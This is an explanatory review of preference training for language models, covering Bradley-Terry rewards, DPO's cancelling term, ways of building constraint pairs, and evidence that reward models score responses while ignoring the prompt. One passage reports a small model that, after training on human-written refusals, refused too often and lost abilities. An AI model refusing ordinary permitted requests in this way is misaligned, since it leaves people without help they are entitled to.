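# Learning prompt constraints from preferences over responses and over prompts

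## How preference training works and what a prompt constraint is

Preference training adjusts a language model after its initial training on general text. A person, or a model standing in for one, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. Prompts often contain explicit requirements, or constraints, such as a word limit, a format or a word to avoid. Researchers disagree about whether comparing responses teaches a model to obey these constraints, or whether a model can do well in training just by learning what good responses look like in general.

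Suppose prompt $x_1$ asks for a description of Lisbon in at most 50 words, and prompt $x_2$ asks for one of at least 150 words. Two responses are both accurate and readable, but $y_1$ has 40 words and $y_2$ has 180. A careful reader should prefer $y_1$ for $x_1$ and $y_2$ for $x_2$. Each of these is an output preference, a judgement that one response is better than another for the same prompt. Standard preference training uses only output preferences, and an ordinary dataset would be unlikely to contain both of these prompts.

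### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that later work builds on, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts and the model trained to imitate them. Imitation supplies only positive examples, so the training data might include a 40-word description of Lisbon to copy, but nothing to show that a 180-word one would have been wrong.

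Next, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking produced a set of pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for how good the response is.

Labellers supply choices, though, and a reward is a number, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards:

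$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the other one. The model predicts probabilities, so it can allow for some disagreement between labellers. This is necessary because the labellers who produced the InstructGPT data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

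Only differences within a prompt enter this formula. Add five to the reward of every response to $x_1$ and no predicted choice changes.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) for these updates. A reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of text it has seen, so the objective also includes a penalty for drifting:

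$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can end up producing only a few answers that happen to score well.

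### DPO and the term that cancels

This pipeline is awkward to run, since it needs a separate reward model and fresh samples throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the preference pairs directly. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

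The best model takes the reference model's probabilities, boosts the responses with high reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Unfortunately $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response anyone could write to the prompt, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward through the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

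The first term is the implicit reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much likelier the trained model makes the response than the reference model does. The second is the troublesome one, but it depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and when both responses answer the same prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both and drops out. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from two models and a set of pairs:

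$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h_w - h_l)\big]$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the implicit rewards of the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, computed with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$. The quantity inside the sigmoid, called the margin, is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, for the Lisbon pair for $x_1$, some training makes $y_1$ twenty times as likely as it is under the reference model and $y_2$ half as likely. The implicit rewards are then about 0.30 and −0.07, so the margin is 0.37 and the loss is 0.53. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss doesn't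 include the reason $y_1$ won, which may be the 50-word limit or the labeller's preference for short answers.

This cancellation requires two responses to the same prompt. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses single scored responses, such as those collected by a thumbs-up button. Without a second response, the term doesn't cancel, so the method has to train a second function of the prompt to stand in for it.

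Most of what holds for DPO here also holds for the many methods related to it. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) algebraically reduced 33 preference methods and found that ten of them, including DPO, have the same objective. Several others, such as SimPO and IPO, differ in how they score a response or in the shape of the loss, but they still widen a margin between two responses to the same prompt.

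### What counts as a constraint

A constraint is a requirement stated in the prompt that a response can meet or break. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this with a check $V(y, c_i)$ for each of a prompt's constraints $c_1, \dots, c_m$. The check returns 1 if response $y$ meets constraint $c_i$ and 0 if it does not, so the product of the checks is 1 only if the response meets every constraint.

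A few lines of code can check whether a response meets a word limit. Constraints that code can check this way are called verifiable constraints. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls them hard, and uses "soft" for requirements of style or coherence, which can't be assessed without reading the response. Researchers usually have a second language model judge the soft ones. *VerIF* (2025) gives some support for this split. It compared the two kinds of check and found that code was more accurate on hard constraints and a judge model was more accurate on soft ones.

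Programs and judge models can both be wrong about whether a response meets a constraint. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* that the standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is unclear. Programs can be too literal, so if the prompt demands a particular closing sentence and the model prints it in bold, a plain text match will fail a response most people would pass. Judge models can also be more lenient than programs. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) used prompts with five verifiable constraints each and scored the responses both ways. The programs passed 57.4% of responses on all five constraints, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 81.5%.

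Those figures use strict scoring, which counts a response only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. The alternative is to report the share of individual constraints met, which can be much higher. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. With ten constraints, the probability drops to about 0.35.

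Treating constraints as independent is a decent approximation if each one's success rate is measured with the others present. Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of single constraints to predict how often models would meet five at once. The prediction was off by 0.04 on average when the rates came from prompts with five constraints, and by 0.21 when they came from prompts with one. Most of the larger error arises because models become worse at a given constraint when others accompany it. In a coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under a character limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five more. That model dates from 2024 and the example is extreme, but it shows why success on one constraint at a time can be a poor guide to success on several.

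Many of the results in this field use IFEval, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more verifiable constraints from a list of 25 types, such as "at least / at most N words", and short programs do all the scoring. "Prompt-level" accuracy is the all-or-nothing figure described above, whereas "strict" means that the program checks the response exactly as written. "Loose" accuracy also accepts a response that passes after bold markers or an opening line are removed. In 2023 GPT-4 met 83.57% of the individual constraints and satisfied 76.89% of the prompts in full.

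Scores have since come close to the maximum. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best score of 96.8, with LFM3-1.7B, a small model from Liquid AI, just behind. A high IFEval score therefore no longer does much to distinguish a model from its rivals. It also may not carry over to unfamiliar constraints, since *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints.

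A preference label does not record whether either response satisfies a constraint. Given $x_1$, a reader would reasonably prefer a 60-word description of Lisbon to the 180-word one, though both break the limit. A reader may also prefer a lively response that breaks a rule to a dull one that keeps it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) reports trying to test its checker on LLMBar, an existing set of preference pairs meant to reflect instruction following, and abandoning it as unreliable because "preference does not indicate instruction following". Ouyang and colleagues had already separated the two by asking labellers to record, as a separate yes-or-no item, whether a response satisfied the stated constraint.

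### Turning the comparison round

An output preference compares different responses to the same prompt, while an input preference compares different prompts for the same response. For example, the 40-word description $y_1$ fits $x_1$ better than it fits $x_2$, because it meets $x_1$'s limit of 50 words but falls far short of $x_2$'s minimum of 150. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, build their training data from prompts and responses arranged like those in the Lisbon example, because they think comparing responses alone makes fine-grained constraints hard to learn.

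Input preferences carry information about the reward that output preferences lack. Raising every reward under $x_1$ by five leaves all output preferences unchanged, but it can reverse the ranking of $y_1$ under $x_1$ against $y_1$ under $x_2$. The $\log Z$ terms also do not cancel in such a comparison, because each prompt has its own sum. It is less clear that the language model needs the extra information, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by an amount that depends on the prompt lead to the same best model under the penalised objective.

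The first question is whether output preferences suffice in principle, that is, whether the model that best fits enough varied and accurate pairs would also obey the constraints. The Lisbon example suggests how the pairs must vary. A reward that simply favours short texts explains the choice of $y_1$ under $x_1$. It fails only when the data also includes $x_2$, or a similar prompt, for which the longer text is preferred.

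Results are mixed on whether output preferences suffice in practice, with the data people have. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less" more often than GPT-3 did, but it was trained on both demonstrations and preference pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. More recently, *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building a company's in-house model, reports that DPO on data made for instruction following did not improve constraint scores, and responses grew about 1.5 times longer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents the training of an open model, reports an IFEval score of 80.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 80.0 after DPO on a fixed set of pairs. The same DPO stage raised the score on Multi-IF, a multi-turn conversation test, from 74.0 to 77.2. Online DPO, in which the model being trained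 generates new responses to compare, raised the IFEval score to 86.1.

If output preferences do fall short, developers could try adding input preferences to the loss. They could also keep the ordinary loss and change the prompts in the data so that changing a constraint changes which response is preferred. A third option is to replace the overall comparison of responses with a reward for each constraint the model meets.

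## The case that preferred responses are enough

A language model in use has to choose a response to the prompt it receives, but never has to choose between prompts. On this view, comparing responses to the same prompt can therefore teach a model everything it needs to learn about constraints, and the mathematics of DPO supports the claim.

### Why comparing responses loses nothing in principle

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by some function of the prompt, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Equivalent rewards, as already seen, lead to the same output preferences and the same best model. The second point holds because switching from $r$ to $r'$ multiplies the weight of every response by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and it multiplies $Z(x)$, the sum of those weights, by the same factor:

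$$\pi_{r'}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{f(x)/\beta}}{Z(x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}} = \pi_r(y \mid x)$$

So output preferences can't reveal $f(x)$, but the model has no use for it.

Everything else about the reward can be recovered from the preferences. If $p$ is the chance that a reader prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

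Enough comparisons for one prompt therefore determine all of its rewards, apart from a shared constant that doesn't matter. Those rewards determine the best model.

Suppose that, for the two Lisbon prompts, three in four readers prefer the 40-word $y_1$ when the prompt asks for at most 50 words, and three in four prefer the 180-word $y_2$ when it asks for at least 150. These preferences between responses, without any comparison between prompts, give a reward gap of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of $y_1$ for the first prompt and $y_2$ for the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best model multiplies the reference model's odds between the two responses by $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ in favour of the one that fits the prompt.

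DPO adds no restriction of its own. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family of equivalent rewards contains one that DPO's implicit reward can express, namely the one for which $Z(x) = 1$.

### What the argument assumes

These results apply to a model that fits the true preference probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues attach conditions to the results, including a "suitable" distribution of preference data, and these conditions are hard to meet for constraints.

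The comparisons have to cover the relevant responses for every kind of prompt. If both responses to the 50-word prompt always have fewer than 50 words, the labels contain no information about the limit. The proof also treats each prompt separately, but a real dataset may have only one pair for a prompt, and none for the prompts users write later. A trained model has to generalise across prompts, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

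Some evidence suggests that the variety of prompts matters more than the number of comparisons. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. When they expanded a public preference dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by forming more pairs from the same prompts, average performance after DPO hardly changed. Adding new prompts improved it. These averages cover many skills, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

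The model must also be able to represent a reward that depends on the exact wording of the prompt, and it needs enough data to distinguish that reward from simpler ones that fit almost as well. Finally, the labels must favour responses that meet the constraint, but readers don't always choose those responses.

Given these conditions, poor results from ordinary preference data don't refute the view, since the two responses in a pair may seldom differ in whether they meet a constraint. But if the view is right, DPO with its usual loss should teach a constraint when trained on pairs in which the winner meets it and the loser breaks it. Several groups built such pairs in 2024.

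### Sampling and checking

One way to get the pairs is to sample several responses to a prompt and sort them with a program. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) automated this with AutoIF, the method in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*. They wrote a small set of instructions by hand, each with a single constraint, and had a language model produce variations. The model then wrote checking programs and test cases for each instruction. They kept a program only if it ran and gave the right answer on more than half of the test cases. The model also translated each program back into an instruction, and they discarded any original instruction that contradicted its translation.

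Dong and colleagues attached the surviving constraints to ordinary user queries, then sampled responses. A response could serve as a winner if more than half of the programs passed it, and as a loser if none did. They also had the model rate how well each constraint fit its query, so that they could remove combinations such as a news article of at most two words.

Before this training, Qwen2-7B fully satisfied 43.6% of IFEval prompts under loose scoring. With GPT-4 generating the data, supervised fine-tuning on passing responses raised the score to 52.9%, and DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.3%. With Qwen2-72B generating the data, the scores were 44.5% and 44.7%, so the pairs added almost nothing. GPT-4 produced about 15,000 pairs and Qwen2-72B about 4,000, but GPT-4 was also the better programmer, so it is hard to tell whether the quantity or quality of the data made the difference.

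Qwen2-72B-Instruct improved without a stronger teacher, from 80.4% to 82.3%, through online DPO on data it generated itself. But the smaller model's gain from DPO on GPT-4's pairs didn't carry over to FollowBench, a benchmark that includes open-ended constraints and uses a judge model to score them. Its score there fell slightly, from 55.1 to 54.4.

### Correcting a failed response

Sampling is wasteful if a model almost never succeeds. He, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *From Complex to Simple*, wrote 1,467 prompts, most with three to five constraints, and LLaMA2-13B-Chat met every constraint in only 6.4% of them. So they used a script to list the constraints each failed response had broken, and had a stronger model, GPT-3.5-turbo, correct them one at a time.

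This produces a chain of drafts. If the original response broke three constraints, the chain contains the original and three successive corrections. The final draft is paired with each of the three earlier drafts and is the winner in every pair.

The corrected responses met every constraint 35.0% of the time, compared with 21.5% for new responses written by GPT-3.5-turbo. About two thirds of the preferred responses therefore broke at least one constraint, but the pairs can still be useful as long as the final draft breaks fewer constraints than the earlier ones.

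He and colleagues then compared several ways of training on the same prompts. LLaMA2-13B-Chat originally satisfied 29.9% of IFEval prompts in full. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-turbo's own responses raised this to 41.2%, and fine-tuning on the corrected responses raised it to 46.2%. Training on the pairs gave 48.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitating good responses. The contrast with bad ones added two points for this model, about four for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2, and only 0.2 for Mistral-7B.

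He and colleagues added the supervised loss to the DPO loss, so the comparison doesn't test DPO alone. They added it because DPO can lower the probability of both responses while still widening the margin between them.

Training on pairs helped more on harder prompts of the same kind. With six or seven constraints per prompt, the model trained on pairs met every constraint in 7.5% of prompts, compared with 5.0% for the model trained by imitation. On CELLO, a Chinese benchmark with mostly different constraints, imitation did much better, scoring 56.1 against 44.2 for pairs. Both beat the original model's 40.2, but the gains from pairs were fairly specific to the constraints in the training data.

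### Length limits

The largest effect comes from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University. They started with 3,200 ordinary preference pairs and dropped those whose responses differed by fewer than ten words. They then made two new copies of each remaining pair, adding a sentence at the start of each prompt that set a word limit. In one copy, both responses fit within the limit, so the original label is kept. In the other, the limit falls between the two lengths, so the shorter response is labeled as preferred, whatever the original label. The researchers then ran ordinary DPO on the old and new pairs together.

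The test used 802 prompts, each with a length limit equal to the length of the shortest response from three strong models. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 62.6% of the time before any fine-tuning and 65.8% of the time after DPO on the original pairs. When the training data included the length-limited pairs, the rate fell to 7.1%.

Other results make it unlikely that the model simply learned to write less. On prompts without a limit, it wrote 220 words on average, compared with 211 for the model trained on the original pairs alone. When the researchers tightened the limits step by step to a tenth of their original size, its violation rate stayed below 10%, while the standard model's climbed to almost 100%. By contrast, a variant of DPO that penalises length in general reduced violations only to 45.0% at the original limits, and also did worse as the limits tightened.

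The researchers changed the prompts by adding length limits, and many pairs of responses appear under two different limits with opposite labels. The experiment is good evidence that a loss comparing responses to the same prompt can teach a length limit, but it doesn't show that the prompts people normally collect would be varied enough.

### Constraint pairs in larger training runs

A developer training a general-purpose model has to mix constraint pairs with data for many other skills. The DPO stage for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model used 271,409 pairs, of which about 20,000 came from a set called Persona IF. Lambert and colleagues built this set by having GPT-4o relax one constraint in each prompt, then using a response to the relaxed prompt as the loser for the original. For example, GPT-4o might raise a 50-word limit to 200 words, and a 180-word response to the relaxed prompt would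 be the loser for the original.

For another set, the team added constraints to general instructions, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. When they later used programs to check more than 66,000 response pairs made this way, only about 26,000 of the preferred responses met their constraints. A high overall rating was therefore a poor guide to whether a response followed the prompt.

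Adding those 26,000 verified pairs raised the IFEval score by only one point, whereas adding Persona IF raised it substantially. This is probably because the programs checked only the winners. If the loser also met the constraint, the pair contains no information about that constraint. Persona IF is designed so that the loser violates the constraint.

The complete DPO stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 72.8 to 81.1, but raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 82.1 to 82.6. The larger model's data didn't include Persona IF, which might explain its smaller gain, but the model also started more than nine points higher and had less room to improve.

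More recently, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Index SLM Technical Report* that contrasting chosen and rejected responses teaches a model the constraints in an instruction. Their model has 1.9 billion parameters and comes from the Chinese video company Bilibili. The team wrote and labelled its constraint pairs by hand. The report calls length control "a representative success case" but includes no measurement of it. On the team's own test of about 300 prompts, the instruction-following score rose only from 2.143 to 2.178 out of 3 after DPO.

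The 2024 experiments mostly used models that were initially weak at following constraints. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning*, Li and colleagues retested these ways of building pairs on somewhat newer models, as baselines for their own method, which alters the prompts. Each approach supplied 12,000 pairs for DPO. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model met every constraint. Both models scored much lower on IFBench, a newer benchmark, than on IFEval.

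| Source of pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 26.5 | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| Plain sampling and checking | 75.7 | 24.8 | 81.5 | 23.8 |
| Corrected responses, as in He and colleagues | 74.1 | 27.6 | 76.9 | 33.7 |
| AutoIF, from Dong and colleagues | 74.1 | 31.3 | 84.3 | 35.7 |

The IFEval columns use only 108 held-out prompts, so Llama's drop after training on corrected responses is a difference of four prompts. IFBench has 294 prompts, and Llama's gain from AutoIF on it is about 39 prompts, which is harder to attribute to chance. So ordinary DPO on constraint pairs can clearly help, but how much depends heavily on the model and on how the pairs were made.

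### When the responses differ in other ways

Two responses to the same prompt usually differ in more than one respect. The winner may meet the word limit and also have a friendlier tone, better facts or a different order. A language model writes a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the implicit reward is a sum over all of them:

$$h = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

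Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Training raises the whole sum for the preferred response and lowers it for the rejected one, including the terms that have nothing to do with the constraint.

With enough pairs, unrelated differences should average out. If a friendly tone is as common among losers as among winners, training shouldn't make the model friendlier. Differences that correlate with meeting the constraint are the problem. Short responses are more likely to avoid a banned word, so a model trained to avoid banned words might learn to be brief. In He and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-turbo had edited every winner but not the original responses, so a model could pick up traces of GPT-3.5-turbo's style.

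For its safety data, the Bilibili team first tried pairing refusals written by people with the model's own responses to unsafe requests. The human refusals were unlike anything the model would normally write, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. These side effects went away when the team prompted the model to write the refusals itself.

Minimal corrections address the objection by changing only the part of the response that breaks the constraint. Suppose a prompt bans the word "historic", and the model writes "Lisbon is a historic port on the Tagus". A minimal correction is "Lisbon is a busy port on the Tagus". Both responses begin with "Lisbon is a", so those words contribute equally to the two implicit rewards and cancel out of the margin. The words after the change contribute slightly different amounts because they follow different text, but most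 of the margin should come from "busy" and "historic".

Li and colleagues describe two methods along these lines. BMC makes small changes to a losing response to turn it into a winning one. SPAR has the model correct its own failed responses step by step, searching over possible revisions. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with SPAR and online DPO, its IFBench score rose from 26.5 to 33.7 and its IFEval score rose by one point, but its FollowBench score fell from 50.9 to 29.6. The cause of the fall isn't clear, but closely matched pairs evidently don't guarantee a general improvement.

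Some constraints also can't be met with small corrections. Cutting a 180-word description to 50 words removes most of it, so the shorter version will differ in content as well as length.

Minimal corrections leave another ambiguity. A model can fit every pair by avoiding "historic" everywhere, unless the data also includes prompts for which the preference is reversed, as with the two Lisbon prompts. The argument that preferred responses are enough therefore depends on how often such prompts appear in the data developers use.

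## The case that training can teach a model to ignore the prompt

The preference loss falls whenever the winner's score rises relative to the loser's, whatever the reason. If few prompts in the data reverse a preference, a model may therefore fit the data by learning which responses are better in general, without using the prompt.

### How the shortcut works

Any reward can be written as a sum of three parts:

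$$r(x,y) = g(x) + f(y) + h(x,y)$$

Here $g$ depends only on the prompt. The prompt-free reward, $f$, depends only on the response, and might favour long or confident texts. The prompt-related reward, $h$, depends on how the response fits the prompt, so a reward for staying within a word limit belongs here. (This $h(x,y)$ is one part of a reward, whereas $h_w$ and $h_l$ in the DPO loss were whole implicit rewards.) The margin for a pair in which $y_1$ won is

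$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = f(y_1) - f(y_2) + h(x,y_1) - h(x,y_2)$$

As before, $g$ cancels. The loss depends only on the sum of the differences in $f$ and $h$, so on any single pair, a difference in $f$ lowers the loss as much as an equal difference in $h$.

Suppose every response in a dataset appears only once. If $f$ is $c$ for every winner and $-c$ for every loser, and $h$ is zero, then every margin is $2c$ and the loss on each pair, $\log(1+e^{-2c})$, approaches zero as $c$ grows. This reward fits the data perfectly and ignores every prompt. The same approach works whenever a single ranking of all the responses puts each winner above its loser. It fails if the same two responses also appear under another prompt with the opposite label.

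The Lisbon example shows both cases. Suppose $f$ gives the 180-word text a lead of 2 over the 40-word text, and $h$ is zero. If the data contains only $x_2$, which asks for at least 150 words, the loss is 0.13. Adding $x_1$, which asks for at most 50 words, makes the same reward worse than having no preference:

| Reward | Loss on $x_2$ | Loss on $x_1$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
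| $f$ favours the longer text by 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| $h$ favours the text that fits the prompt by 2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The two prompts and two responses form crossed pairs because the prompts differ in a constraint and each response is the better one for only one of them. No choice of $f$ alone can bring the total loss below 1.39, because any lead it gives one response raises the loss on one prompt more than it lowers the loss on the other. The ordinary loss can fall further only if the model learns some $h$. Some methods also combine the two comparisons into one margin, from which $f$ also cancels.

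Ordinary datasets rarely contain such reversals. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that there are far more possible responses than entries in any dataset, so different entries usually contain different pairs. Both responses in a pair were also usually written for the same prompt. If both are on topic, they may differ mostly in general quality, which leaves little for $h$ to explain.

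A neural network has to learn features that many winners share, such as length or formatting, because it doesn't choose a separate value of $f$ for each response. These features also predict the winners in new pairs from the same source, so high accuracy on held-out data doesn't rule out the shortcut.

Learning $f$ early can also slow the learning of $h$. The gradient of the loss with respect to a margin $m$ has magnitude $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 when the margin is zero and 0.12 when it is 2. Once a general preference for long texts has produced a margin of 2 on the $x_2$ pair, that pair contributes about a quarter as much to further learning as it did at zero margin, including learning about the word limit.

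So a model can fit the data while ignoring the prompt, but it won't necessarily do so. Reward models usually start out as language models, which already relate responses to prompts, and the loss doesn't penalise $h$. Experiments are needed to measure how much of a trained reward comes from each part.

### Swapping the prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two of the datasets used to train it. They computed the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses under the original prompt, then kept the same responses and recomputed the gap under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts still centred on their original values.

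If the new prompt asks for a cake recipe, neither description of Lisbon is useful, and a reward based on fit should score them about equally. The persistent gaps therefore suggest that most of the difference came from $f$. Some of the contribution from $f$ may be harmless, since a clear and accurate text is better than a muddled one for most prompts.

A random prompt is also a much cruder change than a new word limit. A reward model might score two irrelevant texts by their general quality and still apply a word limit correctly when both texts are about the right city. The experiment is good evidence that this model's reward gaps depend mostly on the responses, but it doesn't measure how the model treats constraints.

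### Estimating the prompt-free part

The split into $f$ and $h$ isn't unique. Adding a bonus for long texts to $f$ and subtracting the same bonus from $h$ leaves the reward unchanged, so measuring the parts requires a rule for dividing the reward between them. Mao and colleagues define the prompt-free gap by which response the reward model would score higher if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related gap is the change that comes from knowing the prompt.

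If responses are compared by their average reward over many prompts, a few extreme scores can dominate the result. In the paper's example, $y_1$ has a reward of 1,000,000 for one prompt in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while $y_2$ has a reward of 0 for that prompt and 1 for the rest. The averages are 1,000 for $y_1$ and 0.999 for $y_2$, although $y_2$ is better for 99.9% of prompts.

Mao and colleagues therefore average preference probabilities instead. Write $\Delta r(x)$ for the reward gap between two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap is the number $d$ for which

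$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Subtracting $d$ leaves a prompt-related gap that, averaged over prompts, favours neither response. This condition is derived from two information-theoretic requirements: the prompt-related preference should contain no information about the prompt-free one, and should otherwise vary as much as possible.

Suppose a reward model scores the longer Lisbon text 3 points above the shorter one under $x_2$ and 1 point above it under $x_1$. If the two prompts have equal weight, the prompt-free gap is 2, because $\sigma(1)$ and $\sigma(-1)$ average to one half. The prompt-related gap is then $+1$ for $x_2$ and $-1$ for $x_1$. The word limit shifts the model's scores in the right direction, but the model's general preference for longer text is stronger, so it wrongly picks the longer text for $x_1$.

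The average falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find the answer. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, the search starts with the range from −10 to 10 and tries the midpoint, 0. The average there is 0.84, which is too high, so $d$ must be between 0 and 10. At 5 the average is 0.07, which is too low, so $d$ must be below 5. Repeating these steps narrows the range to $d = 2$. The search needs no second reward model.

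The result depends on which prompts are averaged and how each is weighted. In principle, a prompt's weight should be proportional to the probability that it produces those two responses. These weights can be calculated if the responses come from a model whose probabilities are available. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn prompts. In the Lisbon example, raising the weight of $x_2$ from 50% to 90% raises the prompt-free gap from 2 to about 2.8. With all the weight on the original prompt, the whole gap counts as prompt-free by definition. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing pairs within a dataset than as an absolute measure of how far a model ignores prompts.

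Real rewards also may not be sums. Mao and colleagues tested this case with a simulated reward that multiplied a factor for length by a factor for fit. Most pairs with a shorter winner still had lower prompt-free gaps than pairs with a longer winner, as expected when the bias favours length.

### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues used the estimate to choose training data. At each step, they computed the prompt-free gap (winner minus loser) for each pair in a batch and sorted the gaps into a low and a high cluster. They trained the reward model on the low cluster with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and returned the other pairs to the pool. The substitute prompts were used only to measure the gaps.

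If a reward model already favours long texts, a pair with a longer winner tends to have a large gap, so the method delays training on it. A pair with a shorter winner has a small or negative gap, so the model trains on it. The method thus favours pairs that the model's general preferences don't already explain.

To test it, they made a dataset from SHP, a public set of human preferences, and deliberately biased it so that the longer response won in 80% of the pairs. A reward that depends only on which response is longer can do well on this data without using the prompt. Its best margin, $\log 4$ (about 1.39), lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50.

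They scored the resulting models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, so guessing would score about 50%. Ordinary training gave an average of 50.6% and their method gave 55.8%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 86.8%, and safety, where it rose from 36.4% to 45.1%. On the harder chat questions, accuracy rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so the model was still wrong more than two thirds of the time.

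Another experiment comes closer to testing constraints. Mao and colleagues added length instructions to prompts in half of SHP, creating what they call adversarial pairs. They describe adding these pairs to the data, so many responses probably appear both with and without the instruction. If so, the design resembles crossed pairs, but only for part of the dataset.

Ordinary training on the altered data gave a RewardBench average of 46.4, compared with 52.0 on the original data. The new method scored 51.6 on the altered data. Altering the prompts therefore harmed ordinary training, and the new method recovered nearly all of the loss but did not exceed the score from ordinary training on the original data. Reasoning fell the most, from 49.0 to 36.5, and the new method brought it back to 46.7.

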